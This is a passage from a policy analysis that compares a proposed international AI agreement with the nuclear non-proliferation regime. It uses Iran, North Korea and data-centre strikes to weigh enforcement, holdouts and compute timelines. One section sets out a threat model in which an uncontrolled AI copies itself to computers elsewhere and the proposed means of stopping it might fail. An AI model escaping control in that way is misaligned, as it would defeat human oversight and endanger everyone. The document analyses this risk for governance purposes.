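Reports also conflict on how often inspectors returned after June 2025. JNS says that they visited Iran only once, from 12 to 15 September 2026, to inspect the Bushehr power plant. That cannot be right for the whole period, because Grossi told his board in November 2025 that inspectors were back and had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA (2025)). Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* names Bushehr, the Tehran research reactor and three other sites in the capital as places they inspected, and Grossi put the total at about a dozen inspections, according to The Jerusalem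 Post. JNS is probably counting only visits since the war of 2026 began. DiCarlo (2026), in *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, told the Security Council in July that the agency had reported no inspections on the ground, which fits a gap from the winter until September.

Inspectors have been in Iran since the bombing, but never at Fordow, the enrichment plants at Natanz or the bombed parts of Isfahan. They first returned under an agreement that Grossi and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had reached in Cairo in September 2025. Iran stopped carrying it out after the UN sanctions came back later that month. The bombing and the sanctions each reduced the agency's access, and the second war cut off the rest for half a year.

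### Iran's case against the inspectors

Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to send the IAEA a special report on the state of its nuclear material after an event such as an attack. Iran has not sent one. In August 2026 Eslami said that inspectors could not enter the bombed sites until Iran and the agency agreed on a protocol for wartime inspections, and no such protocol exists (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).

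The Iranian government mainly fears that what inspectors learn will help its enemies choose targets. American and Israeli strikes followed critical IAEA findings in June 2025 and February 2026, and Iran says the attackers used the inspectors' legal authority as cover. When the US State Department offered $20 million in November 2026 for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money could tempt inspectors to spy for the United States. Grossi replied in a letter that his staff would work to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times.

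Grossi "vigorously" rejected the idea that an IAEA report could set off a military attack (The National, 2025). He has also said that danger to his staff is no reason to keep them out, because they have inspected nuclear plants in Ukraine throughout a longer and more constant war (The Jerusalem Post). The United States and its European partners mainly make a legal argument. Iran is still a member of the NPT, and the treaty does not release members from inspection after an attack.

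They are right about the law, but Iran still has reason to fear that what it tells inspectors will reach its enemies. As a precedent, American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used a UN inspection team in Iraq, separate from the IAEA, to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Israel and the United States did not need the IAEA to find Natanz or Fordow, whose locations everyone knew. But if Iran has moved its uranium since June 2025, a truthful special report would tell the 35 governments on the agency's board where it went, including the United States, which has bombed Iran twice. Iran may also be using the argument to hide something. Outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart, because a government under this threat would keep silent whether or not it had something to hide.

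### Why nobody attacked North Korea

In the spring of 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy the reactor and the plutonium plant at Yongbyon from the air. He was confident the strike would work, but he expected it to start a war. North Korea had thousands of guns and rockets near the border, many within reach of Seoul, and American commanders estimated that the first ninety days of fighting would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops. South Korea's president opposed a strike. In June the former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the nuclear programme, and the United States dropped the plan in favour of talks.

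By 2017 a strike would have had to hit many more targets. North Korea had dozens of weapons at unknown locations, an enrichment industry that foreigners had only partly seen, and missiles that could reach Japan and perhaps the United States. Trump threatened "fire and fury", and officials discussed a limited strike as a warning. In October a Congressional Research Service report estimated that 30,000 to 300,000 people could die in the first days of a war even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. The Pentagon told members of Congress that only a ground invasion could find and destroy every nuclear site with certainty.

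North Korea's guns thus protected it for the twelve years before its first test, and the bomb later added to that protection. Iran had no comparable target to threaten. It relied on missiles and allied armed groups, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences. When Iran retaliated in 2026, it stopped most shipping through Hormuz and launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates alone. That was expensive for many countries, but the prospect of it had not deterred the attack.

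### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Under Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement, members may take "protective actions" against anyone they have credible evidence is building superintelligence or is about to start, whether or not their state has signed. These range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military strikes on particular facilities. Except in an emergency, members must try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force. They must limit harm to civilians, publish a statement of what they attacked and why, and stop once the agreement's technical body confirms that the danger is over. They may not use an attack to take territory or change a government. Other members agree in advance not to treat an action within these rules as aggression.

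The legal argument is that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so stopping it counts as self-defence. Israel made a similar argument about Osirak in 1981, and all fifteen members of the Security Council rejected it. Countries could accept this rule by signing an AI agreement, but a state that didn't sign would not have accepted it and could retaliate as it liked. A country with North Korea's artillery would still be almost impossible to attack.

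The promise of narrow aims would be hard to believe after 2026. The June 2025 strikes were fairly narrow on the American side, but eight months later the United States and Israel were attacking Iran's navy, missile factories and supreme leader under a justification that began with nuclear weapons. The public statement and conditions for stopping in Article XII are meant to prevent such an expansion. No court would enforce them against the United States or China, the members best able to carry out such a strike.

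A rule on the use of force may still be better than none. Governments that believed a rival was close to superintelligence would consider an attack whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and under Article XII everyone would at least know beforehand what might provoke one. Israel, by contrast, changed its red lines for Iran several times in the twenty years before it acted.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

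*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes deterrence without a treaty. It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the resulting AI could dominate that power or escape control. If every power expects this, the paper argues, none will rush to build superintelligence. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

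"Superintelligence Strategy" sets out a ladder of responses to a rival's AI project, which starts with spying, moves to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and ends with physical attacks on data centres. The paper argues that this kind of deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already describes the position of the United States and China. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments say clearly what they would respond to, build large data centres away from cities, and allow some mutual inspection, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial project by mistake.

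Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation replied within weeks that the nuclear comparison is weak, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a first strike to stop somebody else's research. They also doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a project that could be spread over many sites. David Abecassis of MIRI accepts the basic idea but thinks the trigger is too late and too vague. By the time a rival saw that a laboratory was close to an AI that improves itself, the rival might have little time to act, so he wants earlier triggers that are easier to check. Jason Ross Arnold, an American political scientist, doubts that spies could see such a project coming at all, and cites the surprise in Washington at DeepSeek's progress. Hendrycks has answered that deterrence does not need perfect information, because a government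 that thinks it will probably be caught and stopped may decide not to try.

Iran is a partial test of that answer. Israel openly threatened its programme for about twenty years and used several rungs of the ladder, from computer sabotage to killings, but Iran kept enriching and reached 60%. US intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003 and did not resume it. Fear of attack may be part of the reason. If so, the threat helped keep Iran from building a bomb but did not keep it from getting very close. An AI developer that came equally close to a capability limit might cross it without knowing, because nobody can say in advance which training run will be too capable.

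A six-month delay is small for a country that has worked on enrichment for four decades. Between two AI powers it could wipe out the leader's advantage, since Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about half a year. MAIM therefore makes most sense as a threat between close rivals. Those rivals would both be nuclear powers, however, and no state has ever openly bombed another nuclear power's most valued programme.

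### Data centres as targets

The war showed that data centres are vulnerable to military attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after it began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. All three were ordinary cloud facilities used by banks, delivery companies and government departments, and there is no public evidence that any of them was training frontier models.

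Amazon spreads its computing so that customers hardly notice when one building fails. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) cites an American computing professor who explained that losing several neighbouring buildings together is more disruptive. In the Emirates, the drones put two of the region's three groups of data centres out of action. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that more than six months later the damaged facilities were still mostly offline, with five services restored at each location and over 130 still disrupted. Water from the firefighting added to the damage. The continuing war has probably slowed repairs, so a country at peace might recover faster.

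AI data centres are easier to find than these buildings and much more expensive to lose. They tend to be far larger. Hindustan Times puts the cost of one gigawatt at $50 billion or more, most of it for chips and servers. Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, and Emirati officials have raised the possibility of underground data centres and of air defences beside them. Either would add to the cost, and a buried data centre would still need to draw power and get rid of heat.

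A holdout's ability to recover from an attack on its data centres would depend on who would sell it chips. Iran recovered from Stuxnet within months because it makes its own centrifuges, but almost no country can make advanced AI chips. If members of an agreement controlled the supply, a holdout would have trouble replacing a destroyed data centre, and the attack might set it back for years. Without such control, a rich country could pay to rebuild in the four to twelve months that construction takes. Force would therefore work better alongside export controls than in place of them.

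### Models that survive the attack

The centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow are wrecked, but the uranium they enriched over four years is apparently still in Iran, which is why the estimated time Iran needs to build one bomb grew by only six months. A trained AI model can likewise outlast the chips used to train it, and it is much easier to save than uranium because its owner can keep copies in several countries.

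*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some Amazon cloud customers in Bahrain and the Emirates permanently lost their data after the attacks. But a laboratory that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be unlikely to keep it in only one building. Developers also save a model repeatedly during training, so an attack halfway through would destroy the machines, but the developers would lose perhaps a few hours of progress. They could continue from the last saved version wherever they found enough chips.

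An attack can thus delay a training run but cannot undo a finished one. Destroying the chips would still limit how many copies of the model its owner could run at once, which matters if the danger comes from large numbers of AI workers, but much less if a single copy is dangerous. Governments that rely on force would have to act before the training ended. Inspectors or spies would have to tell them about it within weeks, and Article XII's sequence of sanctions and appeals would take longer than that.

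Iran's complaint about inspectors would apply with greater force to an agreement on chips. MIRI's draft requires members to gather chips into declared sites, whose locations are shared with the other members. The system works only if the list is complete, but that would also make it the best target list an attacker could have. A government that expected to be attacked would have a reason to keep some chips off the list, even if it did not plan to train anything forbidden.

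India and Pakistan manage this problem with a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these installations every January, even in years when their armies were fighting. Members of an AI agreement could likewise promise not to attack any data centre that is open to inspection, and reserve Article XII for sites that a state has hidden or closed. The United States and Israel never made Iran such a promise, and in June 2025 they bombed plants that inspectors had been visiting almost every day.

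## Whether one holdout leads others to leave

Governments have defended sanctions and air strikes against holdouts partly as a way to keep other countries from following them. The argument is that if North Korea can leave the NPT and keep its bombs, others will copy it until the treaty restrains nobody. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) describes experts who said they worried less about the small arsenals Iran and North Korea might build than about the darker future that could follow.

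Members could follow a holdout out of the treaty for different reasons. A neighbour might want nuclear weapons because it feared the holdout's weapons. A government with no quarrel with the holdout might notice that it was barely punished for breaking the rules. A ruler might decide that nuclear weapons had kept the holdout's government in power and could do the same for his. An American promise of protection can reassure a neighbour that fears the holdout, but not a ruler who mainly fears the United States.

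### Old forecasts and the nine nuclear states

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Forecasters have usually expected more. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed American intelligence estimates and Western academic studies since 1945 and found them much too pessimistic overall, the academic studies more so than the intelligence estimates. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, collected several American forecasts in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* adds a survey by the office of Senator Richard Lugar.

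| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s | Seven had built or tested them by 1975 |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | Eight more states might have them by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden | China and Israel did; India tested in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs that it later dismantled |
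| CIA, 1975 | Ten more states had the potential and the incentive | Three have built them since: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea |
| Lugar's survey of experts, 2004–05 | Up to seven new nuclear states by 2016 | North Korea tested in 2006 |

The National Interest counts no new nuclear states in the last of these periods, which overlooks North Korea's first test.

Early forecasters mostly asked which countries could build a bomb, when they should have asked which ones wanted to. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Sweden, Canada and Australia later resisted it. Yusuf found that the lists of suspects included every country that eventually built a bomb, but also many that never did. Forecasters were also poor at predicting dates. An American report issued five days before the first Soviet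 test, in August 1949, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Yusuf rates forecasters' fear of a domino effect as low before China's test in 1964 and high afterwards, although nuclear weapons have spread more slowly since the test. According to Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, a new nuclear state has appeared about every seven years on average. None has appeared since 2006, and no member has followed North Korea out of the NPT. However, the countries with most reason to react to North Korea are American allies, so its case is weak evidence of how neighbours without American protection would behave.

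### Whether one bomb prompts another

The political scientist Philipp Bleek tested the domino theory statistically in his dissertation. The Belfer Center's *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?* reports his finding that states whose rivals get the bomb are much more likely to explore the option, but in most cases are no more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb. Bleek thinks one reason is that nuclear weapons are better for defending a country than for conquering others, so states don't always need to respond when a rival gets them. Some states also lacked the money or engineers, and others had an ally with nuclear weapons. A later study by Bleek and Eric Lorber, which Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report, supports the point that countries with a nuclear security guarantee have less incentive to build their own weapons.

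Miller thinks scholars have gone too far in dismissing the theory. In *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014), he found more reactions to China's 1964 test than researchers had believed. Only India went on to build an arsenal, but Miller thinks this is largely because American officials saw the danger and worked to stop the others.

Bleek and Miller could both be right, since Bleek describes what usually happened and Miller asks what would have happened without American pressure. Miller's question matters more for designing an AI agreement. If states had little interest in copying their rivals, a treaty could tolerate a holdout with little harm, but if the United States had to talk them out of it one at a time, a treaty needs someone to do the same.

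Israel, which never joined the NPT, is a better test than North Korea because its rivals lacked the kind of protection that North Korea's rivals had. Miller notes that Libya, Iraq, Iran and Syria all sought nuclear weapons at least partly to counter Israel's. All four belonged to the NPT, and they cheated on it without giving notice of withdrawal. None had built a bomb by December 2026, after decades of sanctions, mismanagement and, in three of the four countries, air strikes on nuclear sites. So a holdout tempted members to break the treaty but did not lead them to leave it.

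Statistics can't settle how much of this restraint the NPT produced, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether the question can be answered at all. Countries that did not want a bomb were the most willing to join, so their restraint afterwards proves little about the treaty. Almost every country is now a member, which leaves few non-members to compare them with.

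### South Korea and Japan

Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, South Korea has had as strong a motive to leave the NPT as any member, and most of its public wants nuclear weapons. The Asan Institute, a research body in Seoul, found about 56% of South Koreans in favour in 2010 and about 76% in 2025. But support drops sharply when pollsters mention consequences such as sanctions or the end of the American alliance. In a 2023 survey by the state-funded Korea Institute for National Unification, it fell from 60% to under 40%.

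Miller lists the same consequences. Foreign suppliers would stop selling South Korea fuel and parts for its nuclear reactors, which provide about 30% of its electricity. China would probably impose sanctions, and the United States might downgrade the alliance. When President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested in January 2023 that South Korea might build its own weapons, the United States responded by reassuring it. In the Washington Declaration that April, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and visits by nuclear-armed submarines, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

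Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, has not sought nuclear weapons, but South Korea is acquiring technology that would make them easier to build. In November 2025 President Trump approved its plan for nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment for civilian use. The Straits Times reported in April 2026 that Grossi wanted an "ironclad guarantee" that nobody would divert the submarine fuel, which can go uninspected for long periods at sea. South Korea has behaved much as Bleek's finding predicts, exploring its options without starting a weapons programme.

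Japan could build a bomb sooner than almost any other country without one. It keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japan's foreign minister, Taro Aso, called for a debate on nuclear weapons, but the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, ruled them out. In December 2025 an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have them, and the government replied that its policy against possessing them had not changed. In polls, most Japanese have opposed a national bomb, unlike most South Koreans.

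Miller predicted in 2024 that neither country would build a nuclear weapon within ten years, because the United States had the means and the incentive to prevent it. He warned that a second Trump administration might not make preventing it a priority. That warning matters more than the polls, since most South Koreans have favored having the bomb for over a decade and their governments have not built one.

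### Saudi Arabia's condition

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible", and he repeated the threat in September 2023. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60% and its exclusion of inspectors have not met that condition, because he was talking about a finished weapon.

The threat is also useful for bargaining. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues note in *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) that Italy and Japan once used their nuclear options partly to get concessions from others. Before the Gaza war of October 2023, Saudi Arabia was asking the United States for a defence treaty and help with nuclear power. Miller thinks such a treaty would probably keep Saudi Arabia from seeking a bomb. In September 2025 it signed a defence pact with Pakistan instead, though it kept negotiating with Washington. Pakistan's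 defence minister first suggested that the pact covered nuclear weapons, then denied it.

Miller worried more about Saudi Arabia than about South Korea or Japan. The United States, Russia and China all want good relations with it, so each might hesitate to punish it for fear of driving it towards the others. France, South Korea, Russia and China could also sell it reactors on easier terms than the Americans would.

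### The lesson of Libya, Ukraine and Iran

Many commentators say that countries without nuclear weapons have suffered for it while North Korea has been safe. The argument grew stronger when Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025. *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (Högklint, 2025) describes the cases of Ukraine and Libya. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. In Libya, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his weapons programme, and one of his sons said the lesson was that "you have to be strong" and never trust NATO.

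Narang and Vaddi (2025), in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, think other governments that want a bomb will now conclude that they should "be like Kim, not like Khamenei". Iran spent decades acquiring the ability to build a bomb but stopped short of building one, which protected it from open attack until 2025. North Korea kept going and used negotiations to gain time. The historian Timothy Snyder predicted in 2022 that nuclear weapons would spread around the world if Russia won in Ukraine.

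The cases are less alike than the argument suggests. Ukraine never had operational control of the Soviet warheads. It could have tried to gain control, but Högklint points out that keeping them would have made it an outcast and put international loans at risk, and Russia would probably have reacted. Most of Libya's centrifuges were still in crates in 2003, so Gaddafi gave up a project that was years from producing a weapon. North Korea's artillery protected it while it built its bomb, and hardly any other country could copy that. During the 2026 war, Al Majalla's *Iran and global lessons in nuclear deterrence* accepted that the lesson had some validity but said that wanting nuclear weapons is different from getting them. It predicts that governments that try to get them will end up as insecure as Iran.

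Grossi went further in Seoul in April 2026, saying that moving towards nuclear weapons "would never give any country increased security" and could lead others to seek them. "Never" is hard to defend, since North Korea's bomb has made invading the country much more dangerous. His claim holds better for the period before a country has a working weapon, when Iraq, Syria and Iran were all attacked.

Miller replies with historical evidence. Pakistan used its nuclear weapons as cover for an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, and he found no evidence that any country started a programme as a result. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 prompted no new programme either, and Iran signed its nuclear deal the following year. But Miller was writing before the attacks on Iran. Governments can also keep early weapons research secret for years, so the absence of a known new programme by late 2026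 is weak evidence that none exists.

The clearest effect so far has been on states that already had nuclear programmes. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason not to disarm, and distrust of American promises hindered talks to restore the Iran deal. Miller expected such distrust to make it harder to restrain existing programmes, even if it did not lead other countries to start new ones.

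### The 2026 Review Conference

The holdouts were a large part of why the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document in May 2026, shortly after nuclear-armed states attacked a member for the second time. According to Arms Control Today, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites. The final draft also left out a paragraph on North Korea that Russia had opposed. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption.

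The five recognised nuclear powers did agree on one aim, to weaken their own disarmament commitments. Together they removed the more specific ones from the draft, and the final version asked them only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. Chatham House thinks many states without nuclear weapons will read this as a sign that the five care about the treaty only for keeping others from getting the bomb.

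The American delegate said that members might have seen "the end of the relevancy" of the review conferences, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the treaty's legal obligations remain. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, describes strong support in words but weak follow-through. Iran and North Korea have thus made it harder for members to agree, and each failure makes it harder to strengthen the rules against the next holdout. The next review conference is in 2031.

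### What kept members in the NPT

Members have complained about the nuclear powers' arsenals for decades, but there is little sign that those arsenals drive proliferation. Miller cites a statistical study that found no significant link between the size of the American arsenal and other countries' pursuit of nuclear weapons. Alliances mattered more. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, showing that its rockets would soon be able to reach American cities, France, West Germany and Italy discussed building a bomb together. The United States then told West Germany that it could not have both the alliance and its own weapons, and gave it a part in NATO's nuclear planning. France turned down American weapons on its soil and built its own, but Miller thinks French leaders wanted great-power prestige more than protection.

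American pressure was weakest when rivalry with the Soviet Union was most intense. Apart from the two superpowers, eight countries have built nuclear weapons. By Miller's count, five of them (Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan) did so during the early Cold War or the renewed tension of the 1980s. The Soviet Union also kept its own allies from building bombs, a role that one reviewer in the ISSF roundtable says Miller neglects.

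Inspections helped states trust their neighbours. Robichaud explains that a state could join both the NPT and a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, such as the one that now covers all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, to show it was not seeking a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, which had each run a secret nuclear programme, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's plants. For most countries, a weapons programme was also expensive and unpopular abroad, and it earned nothing.

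### What would hold members in an AI agreement

An AI agreement could copy nuclear inspections, though members would trust them less where small clusters escape monitoring. The other restraints would be harder to reproduce. The American promise to defend South Korea is credible partly because the United States has nuclear weapons. Under MIRI's draft agreement, both founding members would stop training frontier models, so neither could protect the others with a stronger model than the holdout's. Members would have to rely on the founders to stop a holdout before it finished training.

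The superpowers would also have less reason to enforce an AI agreement than the nuclear treaty. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union asked other countries to renounce a weapon they would both keep. The founders of an AI agreement would have to give up what they asked others to give up, and their own companies would gain most from breaking it. If either founder left, no government would be strong enough to press it to return.

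Members would also have a commercial reason to leave. Nuclear weapons bring a government no income, but AI companies outside an agreement could undercut those inside it. Import bans would protect a member's home market but not its exports, so ministers would regularly hear about lost customers, whether or not anyone felt threatened. But trade can also keep a country in, because an economy that depends on imported AI chips would be vulnerable to sanctions, as Miller found countries with nuclear power to be.

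Members may also fear falling behind more than they fear an attack. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a large one, so South Korea could wait twenty years after North Korea's first test and still be able to match it. If AI could speed up AI research, a holdout's lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Bleek's explanation for why nuclear dominoes are rare would not apply, because waiting would no longer be safe. Members would have reason to leave as soon as they suspected a holdout was ahead.

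Such suspicions can be badly wrong. Yusuf cites a 1957 American intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it had four. A similar mistake about a holdout's data centres could break up an AI agreement over a lead that did not exist. Members would therefore need estimates of a holdout's computing power that they all trusted, even though inspectors could not enter the country.

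### Signs that an agreement is unravelling

In 2020, Brewer and colleagues listed seven trends they thought would make nuclear weapons more likely to spread, including declining trust in American protection, weaker sanctions and growing rivalry among the great powers. Several have worsened since, but no new nuclear state had appeared by December 2026. Trends like these show that members are under pressure, but after sixty years of false alarms, they are poor evidence that members are about to leave.

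Better evidence would be members spending money or taking risks to prepare for leaving. Under the NPT, examples might be South Korea closing an enrichment plant to inspectors, or another country giving notice of withdrawal and suppliers trading with it as before. The suppliers' reaction would matter most, because it would show every other member what to expect if they left.

Members of an AI agreement might stockpile chips, leave new ones off the register, repeatedly train models just below the limit, or raise no objection when their leading researchers move to the holdout country. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, but it would be a serious warning if several members did them at once and cited the same holdout. South Korea's public has wanted a bomb for more than a decade without its government building one. Members of an AI agreement might have far less time to respond, since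 a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months. The review conferences in MIRI's draft, held every three years, would be too infrequent to catch these signs in time.

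## What one country outside an AI agreement could do

Members of an AI agreement would have good reason to leave if a holdout could do them serious harm. Governments have lived with North Korea's nuclear weapons since 2006, partly because the arsenal is small and because warheads harm nobody until someone orders their use. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads, compared with several thousand each for the United States and Russia. Sixty warheads could kill millions of people in South Korea and Japan, but they could not destroy the American forces that would strike back. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States said that a North Korean nuclear attack would mean the end of Kim Jong Un's government.

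That last point has exceptions. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system, and any nuclear state can have an accident. But the automatic strike would still be a response to an attack, which other countries can choose not to make.

### AI dangers compared with a small arsenal

Countries can live with a holdout's nuclear weapons because the harm those weapons could do is limited, threats can deter their use, and a human must decide to use them. Members of an AI agreement could live with a holdout's AI in the same way only if it met the same conditions. Whether it does depends on whether the danger is an AI system its makers cannot control, deliberate misuse, or a decisive military lead.

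| Danger | Would a small project do only limited harm? | Would retaliation deter it? | Must someone choose to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's bombs | Yes | Yes | Almost always |
| AI its makers cannot control | No, if it can copy itself | No | No |
| Deliberate misuse | Only in part | Only if victims can identify the attacker | Yes |
| Decisive military lead | Mostly yes | Until the lead is large enough to prevent retaliation | Yes |

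MIRI mainly fears that a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend and that they will be unable to stop it. The holdout's leaders could cause a catastrophe without wanting one, so threatening them would add little to their existing reasons for taking care. A small project could also do unlimited harm if its system copied itself to computers elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a RAND report on ways to stop such a system, including trying to shut down the global internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Barnett thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding.

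Scher and colleagues therefore compare a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and say members must treat it as a threat on that scale. The comparison depends on how likely AI is to escape control, which is disputed. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, but even a government that put it at 2% would have more to fear from a country building AI carelessly outside the agreement than from a hostile country with a few nuclear weapons.

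Deliberate misuse of AI is closer to the nuclear case, since someone has to choose it. But retaliation deters only attackers whom the victim can identify and is willing to punish. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency without provoking a military response. A cyberattack on a power grid might bring a stronger reaction. A government that released an engineered virus could deny it and might escape blame for months. It would also risk infecting its own people, but that risk would deter a state more than a terrorist group that got hold of the state's AI model.

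A holdout would need an enormous military lead for it to be decisive. To escape retaliation, it would have to neutralise American nuclear submarines as well as missiles and bombers, and North Korea cannot threaten the submarines today. A holdout with few chips could also run only a few copies of its best model at a time, while members of the agreement could run existing models on millions of chips. The danger of a decisive lead therefore comes mainly from a large holdout, such as China or the United States.

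### How long a training run would take

The time a training run takes is the compute it needs divided by the combined speed of its chips. The examples below assume that each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, about half of what an Nvidia H100 can do in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues call that rate of use realistic but optimistic. Newer chips are faster, so a holdout would need fewer of them.

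At that speed, 1,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. They would need about 16 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the largest published estimate for any training run by 2025, and would wear out first. The largest runs have probably grown since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest run in 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and take the same 1,000 chips about 79 years.

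The gap in spending is just as wide. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026), Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the company spent about $31 million every seven hours.

These figures hold only if training methods stop improving, and so far they have kept improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that this improvement is usually measured by plotting, for each method, how capable a model becomes with more training compute. A better method shifts the curve, so the same capability needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 243-fold in five years, and the holdout's 16 years become about 24 days.

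A run takes C ÷ (N × 10^15 × r^t × 86,400) days, where C is the compute needed with today's methods, N is the number of chips, r is the yearly improvement in efficiency and t is the number of years elapsed. The table uses this formula to show how long a holdout would have to wait before a 100-day run could match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run that used 2025 methods.

| Chips | Time with 2025 methods | Wait at 1.5× a year | At 2.5× | At 3× | At 6× | At 60× |
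|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 990 years | 20 years | 8.9 years | 7.5 years | 4.6 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 10 years | 4.4 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.6 years | 1 year | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 58 days | None | None | None | None | None |

The row for sixteen chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, is the least realistic, because a cluster that small might not have enough memory to train a model of that size.

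Matching the 2025 frontier would not by itself give a holdout a catastrophic model, since companies have sold models of that size without causing a disaster. Nobody knows how much more compute a catastrophic model would take. If it took a hundred times as much, a holdout with 1,000 chips would get there after about eight years at the threefold rate, and one with 10,000 chips after about six.

### Which rate of improvement to believe

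*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), from the AI policy research institute GovAI, gives the most recent pooled estimate of the improvement: about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It combines four studies. One found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Another, to which Tadepalli gives half the weight, measured how quickly the cost of running a model at a fixed test score fell, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

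Other estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers models that reached a given test score with less training compute than any before them. The 60× figure is an average weighted by the author's judgement of which scores matter most, and the median across scores is 16. Models that catch up with an earlier one can benefit from what its developers published, and sometimes from training on its answers. A holdout could benefit in these ways only while other developers were ahead of it.

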